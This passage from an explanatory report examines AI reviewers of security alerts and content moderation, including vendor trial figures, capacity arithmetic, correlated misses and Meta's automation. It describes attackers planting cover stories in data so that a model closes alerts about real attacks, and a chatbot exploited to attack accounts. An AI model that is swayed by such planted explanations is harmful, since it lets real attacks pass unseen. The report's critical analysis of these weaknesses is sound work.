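Bono's trial gives the largest estimate of time saved, which again comes from the vendor. Analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from leaving out the emails the AI judged harmless, which the product closes without human review. The 6.5 figure also depends on the AI making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the trial. If its precision and recall were both 80% and a fifth of the emails were malicious, the gain would fall to 3.1 times.

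Analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the AI had classified as harmless. Bono nevertheless argues that having analysts check the emails in this category adds little, because they mostly agree with the AI. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the AI misses 20. Analysts who see only the other 80 will confirm about 70. If they also see the 20, they will catch about 11 more. Whether finding those 11 is worth the time depends on the cost of a successful phishing attack and how many harmless emails the analysts must read.

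### Does AI remove the limit on review?

The main argument for AI reviewers is capacity. At five minutes per alert, the centre with 79,000 alerts a day would need about 820 people to check them all. In the Gemini simulations, a model took at most about six seconds per alert, so six copies running at once could check all the alerts in a day. If they wrongly passed on 1% of the harmless alerts, roughly AIDA's rate, eight people could check the resulting 800 or so false alarms. A model also doesn't get tired, and a flood of decoys that would overwhelm a human team might only increase the computing bill.

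The decoys can still work if the model passes them on, because people review what it passes on. Attackers can also target the model directly. In the Gemini simulations, the model closed more alerts about real attacks when attackers placed cover stories in the data they controlled. Human analysts can fall for a false explanation too, but one that fools a model may work on every copy of it. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, mentions that hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot in May 2026 to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. That chatbot wasn't judging alerts, but the incident shows that attackers will target an AI system that stands between them and an account.

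Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily add independent opinions. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts. The designs used the same model, so they tended to fail on the same cases. An AI reviewer may also share the classifier's errors if the two were trained on similar data, or if the reviewer relies on the classifier's score. Using a model from another developer that doesn't see the score should help, but an organisation would have to measure how much on its own cases.

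A model also cannot bear responsibility, and European law requires human involvement in some decisions. Still, a careful AI reviewer may be better than a careless human one. Moosmann's analysts could rarely explain their decisions, and a moderator apparently confirmed the false accusation against Ryan. These problems are a reason to give human reviewers more time and information, as well as a reason to use AI.

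### Which decisions organisations leave to AI

Organisations differ widely in how much they delegate.

| Organisation | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| The centre in the ten-month field study | Explains commands and helps with writing | Decide about alerts |
| Users of Microsoft's phishing product | Closes reported emails that it judges harmless | Check the emails it judges malicious |
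| Meta | Handled about half of review requests by June 2026 | Handle the rest, including some sensitive accounts |

Meta has gone furthest in automating review. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company aims to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories by the end of 2026. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The error figure is Meta's own, and it would still leave 87 errors for every 100 that people made. It also doesn't show whether wrongful removals fell as much as missed violations. Some employees have warned that the change is too fast and has too little oversight.

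Meta promised more human review for a few accounts. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, it told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Even review within two hours can be too slow. On 17 October, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action.

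When AI closes security alerts, as Microsoft's product does, the main danger is an attack that nobody sees. Users whose accounts are wrongly suspended by AI systems like Meta's know at once and can complain, so complaints reveal some of the mistakes. An organisation that lets AI close alerts has to look for the mistakes itself. If people recheck a random 200 of the alerts the AI closed each week and find no attacks, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the closed alerts were attacks, but with 79,000 alerts a day, that could still be more than a thousand attacks a day.
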